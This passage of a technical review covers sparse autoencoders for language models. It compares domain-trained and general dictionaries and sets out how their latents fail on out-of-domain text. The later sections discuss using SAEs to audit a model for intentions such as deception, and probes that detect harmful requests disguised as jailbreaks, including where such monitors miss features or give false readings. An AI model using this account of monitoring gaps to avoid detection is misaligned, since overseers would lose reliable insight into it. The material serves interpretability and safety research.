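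where $\text{EV}_{\text{other}}$ is the score of the SAE trained on non-medical questions. A fourth SAE, trained on medical prose, would provide a check, because it shares the subject but not the layout. There is also a cheaper test that needs no new training. One could run the existing medical SAEs and Gemma Scope on textbook chapters or case reports. If the medical SAEs kept most of their lead there, the exam layout could not be the main cause.

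A fair comparison between single-domain and general SAEs needs the same training recipe for both, because the amount of training data also matters. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) measured how many different activations an SAE needs before adding more stops improving explained variance. SAEs with 16,000 latents, trained on web text at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, needed 20–40 million. This number roughly doubled with each doubling of the width, reaching 160–320 million for 128,000 latents.

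By this measure, 49 million tokens are enough for the narrowest medical SAEs, borderline for those with 32,000 latents, and too few for the wider ones. If the trend holds, a million latents would need 1.3–2.6 billion activations, although text as uniform as exam questions may need fewer. The wide medical SAEs are probably undertrained, so more text could increase the gain. O'Neill and colleagues suggest training on about 2 billion medical tokens.

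One result suggests that general SAEs may already handle medical text fairly well. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied general Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to MedGemma-4B, a medical model, using 100 medical and 100 general prompts. The SAE left 0.28% of the variance unexplained on medical prompts and 0.26% on general ones. One of its latents was much more active on medical text.

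These percentages are so low that massive activations may be inflating the scores, but their near-equality is still informative if those activations account for a similar share of the variance on both kinds of prompt. It doesn't contradict the medical study, because a general SAE can do equally well on two kinds of text and still do worse on one of them than an SAE trained on that kind of text.

### What the medical SAEs still miss

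O'Neill and colleagues also split the reconstruction error, or dark matter, into linear and nonlinear parts, using the method of Engels and colleagues. On Gemma-2-9B, a linear map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's. This would be expected if the medical SAEs had learned latents for medical features that Gemma Scope lacks. But Gemma Scope would show the same kind of error if it lacked latents for the exam layout, so this test doesn't separate the effect of subject from that of format either.

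They also report a higher nonlinear score for the medical SAEs, and describe what remains as a smaller, mostly nonlinear error. The total error can indeed be smaller. But the nonlinear score is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. If $U$ is the unexplained share of the variance and $R^2$ is the share of the error that the linear map predicts, the nonlinear score is roughly

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx U\,(1 - R^2)$$

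Suppose Gemma Scope leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and the linear map predicts half of that error. The nonlinear part is the other half, or 20% of the variance. If a medical SAE leaves 25% unexplained and the map predicts a tenth of that error, the nonlinear part is 22.5%, which is larger than Gemma Scope's even though the total error is smaller. So if the reported scores follow the formula, the medical SAEs leave more nonlinear error than Gemma Scope.

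Undertraining could be one reason, since part of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE's own mistakes on features it has learned. In any case, the result weakens the paper's conclusion that a reasonably sized medical SAE can learn every feature the domain requires. Comparing SAEs of different widths doesn't settle this, because the widest SAEs also have the highest L0.

### Fine-tuning a general SAE

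Muhamed and colleagues fine-tune a general SAE on a subdomain and call the result a specialised SAE. Fine-tuning requires much less text than training from scratch, and the SAE starts with latents for ordinary language. A different approach leaves the general SAE as it is and trains a second SAE on the first one's error.

A subdomain may have little text of its own, so they begin with a small seed sample and search a large general corpus for similar passages. They compare three ways to do this:

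- BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, and gives rare words more weight.
- Dense retrieval uses a neural network called Contriever to turn the seed and every document into vectors, and takes the documents whose vectors point in the most similar directions. It can find a relevant passage that uses different words.
- TracIn takes a shortlist from either method and reranks it by the dot product $\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$ of the SAE's loss gradients on a candidate $z$ and on the seed $z'$. A high value means that a training step on the candidate should also reduce the loss on the seed.

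For physics, a seed of 9,200 tokens from arXiv papers was expanded by retrieval to 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. A 16,384-latent SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B was then fine-tuned on this text for 1,000 steps. The baseline was the same SAE fine-tuned on unselected OpenWebText. This is a better control than Gemma Scope in the medical study, because both SAEs have the same starting point and get further training.

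The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the model's cross-entropy loss, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation. Between an L0 of 60 and 140, all the selection methods gave lower perplexity on arXiv physics text than the baseline. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and TracIn improved both, though it improved dense retrieval only slightly. The ranking was similar for toxic text, where a seed of about 4,000 tokens was used to retrieve 5.25 million.

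Muhamed and colleagues also tested the SAEs on 700,000 tokens of physics instructions, which cover the same subject in another format. This test comes close to the control that the medical study lacks. Dense retrieval still beat BM25, which did poorly there. Training repeatedly on the seed papers improved results on other papers but worsened results on the instructions. The SAE had apparently learned the papers' layout as well as their subject, which is the same concern raised about the exam questions. Dense retrieval may have held up better because retrieved web text has no single layout.

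The specialised SAE also covered more of the rare words in physics papers than the baseline did. For each latent, the researchers listed the ten next tokens that its writing direction promoted most. The specialised SAE's lists included more of the rare tokens than the baseline's, and many of these were physics terms. This is indirect evidence, because a latent that promotes a word doesn't necessarily detect the concept.

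Their lists of explanations show, for a few latents, how fine-tuning changes a dictionary. Of six low-numbered latents that were active in the general SAE, four kept roughly the same explanation after fine-tuning on physics text, one changed from punctuation to the word "by", and one changed from noun phrases to digits. So even fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that old labels stay correct. Both before and after fine-tuning, most of these latents concern citations, commas or notation rather than physics.

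### Removing gender from a job classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised SAEs are more useful for a task. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Its accuracy on a balanced test set was 24.4% for the worst of the four combinations of gender and job.

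The repair method, called SHIFT, uses SAEs to find latents that carry the unwanted signal and switches them off. The general SAEs had trained on 2 billion tokens from the Pile. The specialised ones were the same SAEs after one pass over another 8 million, which the researchers retrieved using only five biographies. They repeated the test with dictionaries cut to an eighth of their width. Accuracies are in per cent:

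| SAE used | All groups | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to an eighth | 80.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 89.6 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The main result is a gain of 12.5 percentage points for the worst group, which is large for so little extra text. However, the general SAE got no extra training here, unlike in the physics experiment, so some of the gain may come from further training of any kind. The gain also falls to 0.5 points when the classifier is retrained on the original data with the gender latents switched off.

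The gain for the cut-down dictionaries persists after retraining, but these dictionaries are an artificial case. The researchers made them by keeping the first 4,096 latents and discarding the rest, and fine-tuning on many kinds of text might repair some of the damage this caused. They also used labels from the balanced data to choose which latents to remove, so the results show what the dictionaries allow under favourable conditions, not what a person reading the latents would achieve.

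### Giving poorly reconstructed tokens more weight

Even in physics text, some concepts are much rarer than others. Fine-tuning on the average loss still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average over $N$ examples with

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on example $i$ and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Differentiating the formula shows what the tilt does in training. Each example's gradient gets the weight

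$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,t L_j}}$$

If four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.25. A tilt of $t = 1$ gives the last token a weight of 0.71, and $t = 5$ gives it more than 0.999. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and $10^9$, which can put nearly all the weight on the worst-reconstructed example in a batch.

Retrieval makes a rare feature more frequent in the training text, while tilting gives more weight to each occurrence. Tilting can't help when the feature is absent from the batch, and a feature that occurs once per million tokens would appear in only about one in 244 batches of 4,096 tokens. Tilting also emphasises whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, whether or not it is rare, and this could include activations that are merely noisy.

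The researchers first trained SAEs with 64 latents on a tiny children's-story model. Tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, the tilted SAEs covered more rare tokens than SAEs using dense retrieval alone. They matched the other SAEs' perplexity only in a fairly narrow L0 range of about 85–100, and had higher errors outside it.

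Better reconstruction from domain training doesn't by itself make latents easier to interpret. Specialised SAEs without the tilt gave better perplexity than the baseline, but their explanations did not predict activations any better. Only the tilted SAEs had higher F1 scores. Their latents are also broader, which makes them easier to describe but gives less precise control over individual concepts. The higher scores may therefore reflect simpler latents more than better coverage of rare physics concepts.

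Muhamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which wider SAEs had less interpretable latents. If that also holds for medical text, the medical SAE's greater width put it at a disadvantage in the medical study, and O'Neill and colleagues may have understated the benefit of training on medical text.

### Baselines in newer work

Several studies from 2026 train SAEs on a single domain or apply them to one, but they often compare something other than domain-trained and general SAEs. In finance, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) lists earlier work on trading strategies, sentiment and earnings surprises. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) notes that recent clinical work with SAEs has mostly covered particular architectures or parts of medicine. Success in such applications shows that SAEs are useful in the domain, but without a general SAE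 for comparison, it doesn't show whether training on the domain helped.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It trains SAEs on embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare texts. On the CURE test, using embeddings from Google's Gemini, an SAE with 256 active latents scored 59.9, compared with 52.8 for the original embeddings. Sparsity was not the source of this gain, because dense versions of the SAE, which allow as many active latents as the embedding has dimensions, scored 62–63. On the other five tests, the original embeddings beat the SAE.

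*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma Scope SAEs on text used to detect machine writing, much as Muhamed and colleagues did for physics. The SAEs can therefore be compared directly before and after fine-tuning.

Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on web text, mathematical text and Python code, each using the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents, an L0 of 32 and 640 million training tokens. On held-out text from its own domain, the web SAE explained 68.0% of the variance, the maths SAE 66.7% and the Python SAE 71.6%. Because the training setup was the same, the difference of about five points between maths and Python must come mostly from the text.

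Some text is easier to reconstruct than other text, so an SAE's high score on its own domain is weak evidence that specialising helped. A narrower subject is not always easier, since the maths SAE scored below the web SAE. Testing all three SAEs on all three kinds of text, with the same recipe and amount of training, would show what each gains from its own domain.

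## What does a domain-trained SAE miss outside its domain?

A domain-trained SAE should do worse on text from outside its domain. In 2024, researchers measured how much worse by training one SAE on chat logs and another on web text, then testing each on both. This is still the cleanest comparison of its kind, although it covers only one small model. On average, the SAEs did moderately worse outside their own domain, but one of them represented a safety-relevant concept much worse than expected from the averages.

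### Chat logs and web text

The researchers trained both SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each was a ReLU SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens. One learned from LmSys-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and the other from the Pile. The researchers put the Pile passages into the model's chat format as if a user had typed them, so format is a less likely explanation for the results than it was in the medical study.

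In the table, "added loss" is the increase in the model's cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| | Tested on chat | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on chat | 81.2% explained variance, 0.390 added loss | 74.2% explained variance, 0.616 added loss |
| SAE trained on web text | 75.4% explained variance, 0.502 added loss | 80.8% explained variance, 0.280 added loss |

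Outside its domain, each SAE explains less variance than the SAE trained there, and the two gaps are similar. The web SAE is 5.7 points behind on chat, and the chat SAE is 6.7 points behind on web text. The gaps in added loss differ much more. On chat, the web SAE adds 0.112 more loss than the chat SAE. On web text, the chat SAE adds 0.616 and the web SAE adds 0.280, a gap of 0.336, which is three times as large. These added losses multiply the model's perplexity on web text by about 1.85 for the chat SAE and 1.32 for the web SAE.

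Both SAEs do worse outside their training domain, by about the same amount. The chat SAE's added loss rises by 0.226 when it moves from chat to web text, and the web SAE's rises by 0.222 when it moves from web text to chat. The asymmetry arises because the web SAE is better overall. Its added loss averages 0.391 over the two kinds of text, compared with 0.503 for the chat SAE, a difference of 0.112. Matching the training text to the test text lowers the added loss by another 0.224 on average. On web text, the web SAE has both advantages, so its added loss is 0.336 lower than the chat SAE's. On chat, the chat SAE has the matching training text but is worse overall, so its added loss is only 0.112 lower than the web SAE's.

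Web text may give a better dictionary overall because it is more varied and includes some dialogue, but this is a guess. The comparison used only one SAE per dataset and 20 test passages of 2,048 tokens, so chance could account for some of the difference.

Both SAEs also activated more latents outside their training domains. L0 rose from 57 to 71 for the chat SAE and from 63 to 75 for the web SAE. More active latents usually improve reconstruction, so the losses would probably have been larger at equal L0.

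This was also a mild test, because chat logs cover far more subjects than medical exam questions do. An SAE trained only on exam questions would probably lose more on web text than the chat SAE did.

### The refusal direction

The researchers then looked at a single concept. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier work had traced this behaviour to one direction in the residual stream. To find the direction, one takes the average activation on the last token of harmful instructions and subtracts the average for harmless ones. The researchers used 64 pairs of instructions. They then ran the same activations through each SAE and took the difference between the reconstructions:

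$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{f}}$ is the vector of the latents' average activations. The decoder's bias cancels, so the reconstructed direction depends only on latents whose average activation differs between the two kinds of instruction.

The chat SAE's reconstruction was clearly closer to the true refusal direction, both in angle and in squared error. The researchers also ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average activation differed between the two kinds of instruction, kept the top few, and refitted their weights to match the true direction. The web SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than one latent from the chat SAE.

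The top three latents also look different. In the chat SAE, the first two fire at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse, and the third fires at the end of harmless ones. In the web SAE, one fires at the end of harmless instructions, one on layout tokens (often at the end of a reply), and one on line breaks (often in text about chemistry). The researchers based these labels on a quick reading of examples and warn that they could be wrong.

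The web SAE has a latent that seems to respond to harm in general, including words such as "bomb", but it has no separate latent for harmful requests. The researchers suggest that web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful requests, so a separate latent for them would improve reconstruction too little for the SAE to learn one.

To find out whether the text or the model mattered more, they trained two more SAEs on the base model (the version before chat training), again one on chat logs and one on the Pile. The base-model SAE trained on chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. Even an SAE trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens without replies, beat the one trained on 400 million tokens of web text.

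On chat data, the web SAE's explained variance was only 5.7 points below the chat SAE's, but the web SAE spread one important concept over dozens of latents. The researchers didn't run the reverse test of looking for a concept from web text in the chat SAE. By the same argument, the chat SAE should do badly on concepts that people rarely bring up with chatbots.

### Missing directions

A small example shows how a good average can hide a missing concept. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be directions of length 1 at right angles, and let the activation be

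$$\mathbf{x} = 10\,\mathbf{a} + 1\,\mathbf{b}$$

A dictionary that has a latent for $\mathbf{a}$ but none for $\mathbf{b}$ reconstructs $\mathbf{x} = 10\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$ as $10\,\mathbf{a}$. The reconstruction keeps 100 of the 101 units of squared length in $\mathbf{x}$, or 99%. But if a later layer makes the model refuse whenever the amount of $\mathbf{b}$ is above 0.5, the model refuses on the real activation and complies on the reconstruction.

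The average looks even better when $\mathbf{b}$ is rare. If it appears on one token in 1,000 and every other activation is just $10\,\mathbf{a}$, the SAE keeps 99.999% of the total squared length. Someone reading the active latents would see $\mathbf{a}$ on every token and no sign of $\mathbf{b}$.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a more general account of why a dictionary fits new text badly. They consider the $r$ directions along which a model's activations have the largest average squared size. New text can rotate these directions away from the ones that the dictionary mainly covers. They measure the mismatch as

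$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$$

where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the $r$ main directions of the new activations, $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ projects onto the dictionary's $r$ main directions, and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Let $E$ be the extra squared length lost by projecting onto the dictionary's directions instead of the best ones. Then

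$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; E \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_d$ are the average squared sizes along the new text's main directions, from largest to smallest.

Suppose there are two dimensions and $r = 1$, and the average squared size is 9 along the main direction and 1 across it. If new text turns the main direction by 30 degrees, the old direction captures 9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 7, while the best direction captures 9, so the extra loss is 2. Here $\Delta^2 = 0.5$, and both bounds also equal 2.

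The bounds explain why reconstruction gets worse on new text, but they reveal little about missing concepts. They depend on squared size, so with $r = 1$ in the earlier example, losing $\mathbf{b}$ would not count as a mismatch. They also describe a projection onto a few directions, whereas a real SAE selects a few latents out of many. Lim and colleagues found that closing the gap is not enough. They worked with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. When they rotated its dictionary until $\Delta$ was zero, the latents became less important to the model's output.

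They also ran existing SAEs for GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B on three kinds of new text: more recent web pages, financial filings, and prompts meant to make models hallucinate. For comparison, they trained new SAEs from scratch on 100 million tokens of each kind. They measured added loss and comprehensiveness, which is how much removing the 32 most important latents lowers the model's output score. A higher comprehensiveness means that the latents an analyst would look at matter more to the output.

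| Model and new text | Comprehensiveness, old SAE | Comprehensiveness, new SAE | Added loss, old SAE | Added loss, new SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recent web | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.0185 | 0.0375 |
| GPT-2, filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.0089 | 0.0065 |
| GPT-2, hallucination prompts | 1.134 | 1.276 | 0.0406 | 0.0300 |
| Pythia, recent web | 1.536 | 1.681 | 0.0216 | 0.0563 |
| Pythia, filings | 1.690 | 1.848 | 0.0170 | 0.0261 |
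| Pythia, hallucination prompts | 1.425 | 1.855 | 0.0252 | 0.0209 |

The new SAEs were more comprehensive in all six cases, by 8% to 30%, but in three of them they also had a higher added loss. Choosing by added loss would have meant keeping the old SAE in those three cases, even though its top latents mattered less to the model's output. The researchers didn't test the new SAEs on the original text, so the table doesn't show what an SAE trained on financial filings loses on other text.

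### False readings

Unfamiliar text can also activate a latent that represents something else. For example, a feature the dictionary never learned might have a unit-length direction whose cosine with a latent's direction is 0.6. If the feature appears with size 5, the latent gets an input of 0.6 × 5 = 3. With a threshold of 2, the latent fires, and a person reading the dictionary sees its usual label.

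The reconstruction score improves when this happens. If the latent writes 3 units along its own direction, the squared error falls from 25 to 16, so the SAE appears to explain 36% of a feature it doesn't have. We therefore can't use explained variance to tell a correct reading from a false one.

Overlap this large is unlikely to arise by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the closest of 16,384 randomly placed latents would have a cosine of about 0.09 with an unknown direction. Its input would be about 0.46, far below the threshold. Most false readings of this kind should therefore come from latents for related concepts, which makes them harder to notice. If a latent for harm in general fires on a harmful request, the reading looks correct even though it misses what makes the model refuse. But unrelated concepts can also share a latent. Dorrell found one that fires on islands and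 beaches in web text and on indentation in code.

A latent's label can pass a test on familiar text and still be wrong on other text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives an example from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using tokens labeled by their first letter. The latent that best matched the letter b also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". A rule written to describe this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the same task, but its F1 score on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The held-out tokens were too similar to the ones the rule was based on to reveal this problem.

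*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that adding more typos to text made more distinct latents fire in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model infers more concepts from corrupted text. But the SAE may instead need more latents to approximate activations it wasn't trained on, and we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right. The rise in L0 in the Qwen comparison is ambiguous in the same way.

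The meaning of a latent may also depend on correlations in the text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a latent can have a different function when the model handles text in which gender no longer predicts profession. If so, a label that is correct in one setting may not tell you what the latent does in a new one.

### One word with two meanings

Words with several meanings offer a way to measure how precise latents are. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings. For each sentence they recorded which latent was most active on the word. Two of their scores are

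$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

where $TP$ counts same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, $FN$ same-meaning pairs with different top latents, and $FP$ different-meaning pairs with the same top latent. Recall is low when one meaning is spread over several latents. Precision is low when one latent stands for several meanings.

SAEs were trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 small, either on RedPajama, a general corpus, or on the collection of sentences from which the test pairs came. At all three widths tested, the general SAEs had higher recall and the in-domain SAEs had higher precision.

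Higher recall doesn't necessarily make the general SAEs better, because an SAE that always had the same top latent for "space" would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.5. The results suggest that the general SAEs have broader latents, closer to one per word, while the in-domain SAEs more often separate a word's meanings but also more often split one meaning across different latents. Someone monitoring a concept with an in-domain SAE would get fewer false positives from each latent but would have to watch more latents.

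The scores for public SAEs show how coarse these readings can be. One SAE for GPT-2 small had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.60. It therefore had the same top latent for 94% of the pairs with the same meaning and, because the two kinds of pair are equally common, for about 63% of the pairs with different meanings. One for Gemma-2-2B had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.51, so the figures were 74% and about 71%, which is hardly better than chance.

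Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning. If so, the test would understate what the other latents encode. They also tested each in-domain SAE only on text from the domain it was trained on, so it is unclear whether the higher precision of these SAEs would hold on other text.

### Spurious latents from ill-matched training text

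An SAE trained on text that a language model handles badly may learn patterns in the text that aren't real features of the model. *FaithfulSAE* tries to avoid this by training SAEs on text the model generates. The researchers fed the models random tokens and counted a latent as fake if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens.

By this measure, SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer fake latents than SAEs trained on either of two web corpora in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were themselves trained on the Pile, one of the two corpora. But fake latents were rare in every case, making up between 0.03% and 0.6% of the dictionary. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, about 35 of the SAE's 18,432 latents were fake with the model's own text, compared with about 50 to 54 with web text.

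The 10% threshold probably misses most false readings. The SAEs for that Llama model allow 64 active latents per token, so an average latent fires on 0.35% of tokens. A latent that fired on 2% of random tokens would be unusually active, but it wouldn't count as fake. The test mostly finds latents that are active nearly all the time. Random tokens are also very different from real out-of-domain text, such as legal text given to a medical SAE.

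The evidence on instruction data is indirect. The researchers trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values and measured what share of latents had a close match in the other SAE, but they didn't count fake latents in these SAEs. For Pythia 2.8B, which had no instruction tuning, the share was 29% with the model's own text and between 13% and 22% with three instruction datasets. For Pythia 1.4B, only one of the three datasets made a noticeable difference. The share was often higher with web text than with the model's own text. A poor match between text and model may therefore make an SAE less reliable, but the variety of the text also seems to matter.

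The choice of web corpus can affect how well an SAE generalizes. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were tested on five kinds of text. Compared with the SAE trained on the model's own text, the one trained on FineWeb had clearly higher added loss overall, while the one trained on the Pile did about as well. An SAE trained on "web text" may be less general than that label suggests.

### Auditing a model with a narrow dictionary

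An auditor might use an SAE to check whether a model represents something it shouldn't, such as an intention to deceive. An SAE trained on one domain is a poor tool for this, mainly because the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks a feature or the SAE just lacks a latent for it. If a suspicious latent fires, the auditor can read the text and test whether the latent affects the output, but there is nothing to examine if no latent fires.

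A clean result is stronger evidence when the dictionary is more likely to contain the right latent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a harmful feature, and that a latent for it would always fire on the test text and never give a false alarm. A clean result lowers the auditor's estimate to about 1% if the dictionary has a 90% chance of containing such a latent, but only to about 9% if it has a 10% chance.

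A deployed medical assistant also has to refuse requests, handle upset patients and admit uncertainty. O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs on exam questions, which contain few examples of any of this. Even if those SAEs learned every feature in the questions, they may lack the latents that matter most in an audit. Fine-tuning all of a general SAE's weights on medical text may not solve the problem, since the SAE can lose some of the features it had learned.

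An SAE may retain information about a concept even if it has no latent for it. In an image experiment in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, SAEs trained without pictures of tench, a kind of fish, could still partly detect it through combinations of latents learned from other classes. But the researchers chose those combinations using labeled pictures, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such labels. Even with labels, detectors built from latents can perform much worse on new kinds of text, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) raises the possibility that the latents themselves are the cause.

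In the same image experiment, latents that were better at staying inactive on unfamiliar classes could be worse at detecting familiar ones. The paper therefore recommends separately testing three things on new data that a single reconstruction score combines: whether latents stay inactive when their concept is absent, whether they still detect the concepts they learned, and whether the dictionary covers concepts that were absent from its training data.

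For language models, the last of these matters most to an auditor, but none of the studies measured it for a domain-trained SAE. Researchers could measure it with the method Templeton and colleagues used for London boroughs, by listing concepts from outside the domain and checking how many have a latent. The rate of false readings is also unknown. Researchers could estimate it by labeling a medical SAE's latents using medical text, then testing how well the labels predict which legal or programming passages activate those latents.

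## Do the features found in one domain work as detectors in another?

Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its latents are wrong, so good reconstruction on new text doesn't show that each latent still means the same thing there. A more direct test is to pick the latent that best detects a concept in one domain and check whether it still detects that concept in another. Several teams have done this, mostly on Google's Gemma 2 models. Latents usually transferred unreliably, although the ordinary classifiers used for comparison sometimes did no better.

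### How a latent becomes a detector

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one from latents, researchers collect texts with and without the concept, run the model on them, and record the latents' values, usually at the last token, where the model has seen the whole text. The selection rule in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* ranks latents by how much their average value differs between the two groups:

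$$d_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)\right|$$

Here $T_1$ contains the texts with the concept, $T_0$ those without it, and $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$. The researchers keep the top $k$ latents and fit a weight for each. With $k = 1$, the probe applies a slope and a constant to one latent.

SAE latents are usually compared with a linear probe, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$, which has one weight for every entry of the residual stream. A probe that reads one latent before its threshold is also linear, but it can use only the directions in the dictionary. An ordinary probe can use any direction, so it should do better on text similar to its training text. Researchers hoped that latents would do better on new text, because a probe with fewer directions to choose from is less likely to fit accidental patterns.

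Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a rule that depends on only a few features and fits enough training examples will also work on new data, if the features that it and the true rule depend on have the same distribution there. Everything else can change. The theorem takes the features as given, but an SAE has to compute its latents from activations, and a latent may respond differently to the same concept in new text.

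### Can the model answer the question?

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested an abstract concept, whether a question is answerable. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31. They searched for good latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, and tested the best ones on four other datasets:

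- IDK has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD. An unanswerable question might ask where an arrest took place when the passage doesn't give the location.
- BoolQ has yes/no questions. Its unanswerable examples pair a question with the passage from a similar example.
- The equation set gives values such as n = 17 and u = 38, then asks for a result such as n × t.
- The celebrity set asks for the age of a named person, who is either a well-known actor or a random combination of first and last names.

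At layer 31, the best latents reached about 0.8 accuracy on new SQuAD questions, and the linear probe reached about 0.9. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several latents and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK. On the celebrity questions, some latents did reasonably well, but the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ.

The linear probes' accuracy on the other datasets also varied strongly when Heindrich and colleagues trained them on ten different samples of SQuAD. So the results support the claim that answerability is hard to detect across domains more than the claim that latents transfer worse than probes.

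Prompt wording doesn't seem to be the cause, because five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference to either method. The training set mattered more. Searching on BoolQ instead could make results much worse, perhaps because BoolQ contains only one kind of unanswerable question.

Larger groups of latents were more accurate on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did not clearly beat the best single latent, and some did worse. The researchers built groups of up to five by adding one latent at a time, trying each of the 500 best single latents with each of the 50 best smaller groups.

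### Good latents that the search missed

Heindrich and colleagues searched the dictionary separately on each dataset, and each search found latents with an accuracy above 80% on that dataset. At layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions differed from those found on SQuAD.

Such latents are unlikely to be due to chance. If 131,000 independent latents all performed at chance on the 600 celebrity questions, the best would score only about 59%.

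Selection can therefore fail even when coverage is adequate. Suppose one latent fires when a passage lacks the requested detail, and another fires when an equation contains an undefined variable. SQuAD has no equations, so the second latent never fires there and its $d_i$ is zero. A search on SQuAD would rank it last, however well it detects undefined variables, and a larger dictionary wouldn't change this.

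It is less clear whether these latents represent answerability. In the celebrity set, a latent that activates on famous actors would separate the two groups perfectly, and Heindrich and colleagues suspect such latents exist. The SAE may have split one general concept of answerability into several narrow latents, or the model may have no such general concept. Accuracy on separate datasets can't distinguish these possibilities.

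Finding the right latent in a new domain normally requires labeled examples from it, and anyone who has those can also train a linear probe. Latents would still be useful if they needed far fewer labels than a probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 datasets, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. Adding SAE probes to the five standard methods a practitioner could choose from did not improve average performance at any training set size.

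Searching the latents' written labels would require no examples, but the labels can be wrong. In the same study, one latent separated Italian places from others almost perfectly. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on harmful intent in user requests, a concept with more practical importance. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The training data included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless tasks applied to harmful text, such as counting its words. They tested the probes on new text from different datasets, with two unseen jailbreaks and unseen harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

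AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar text and about 0.999 on new text. Single latents from the original Gemma Scope SAEs couldn't fit the training data well. About 20 latents together fit it well and also did well on held-out text of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new text.

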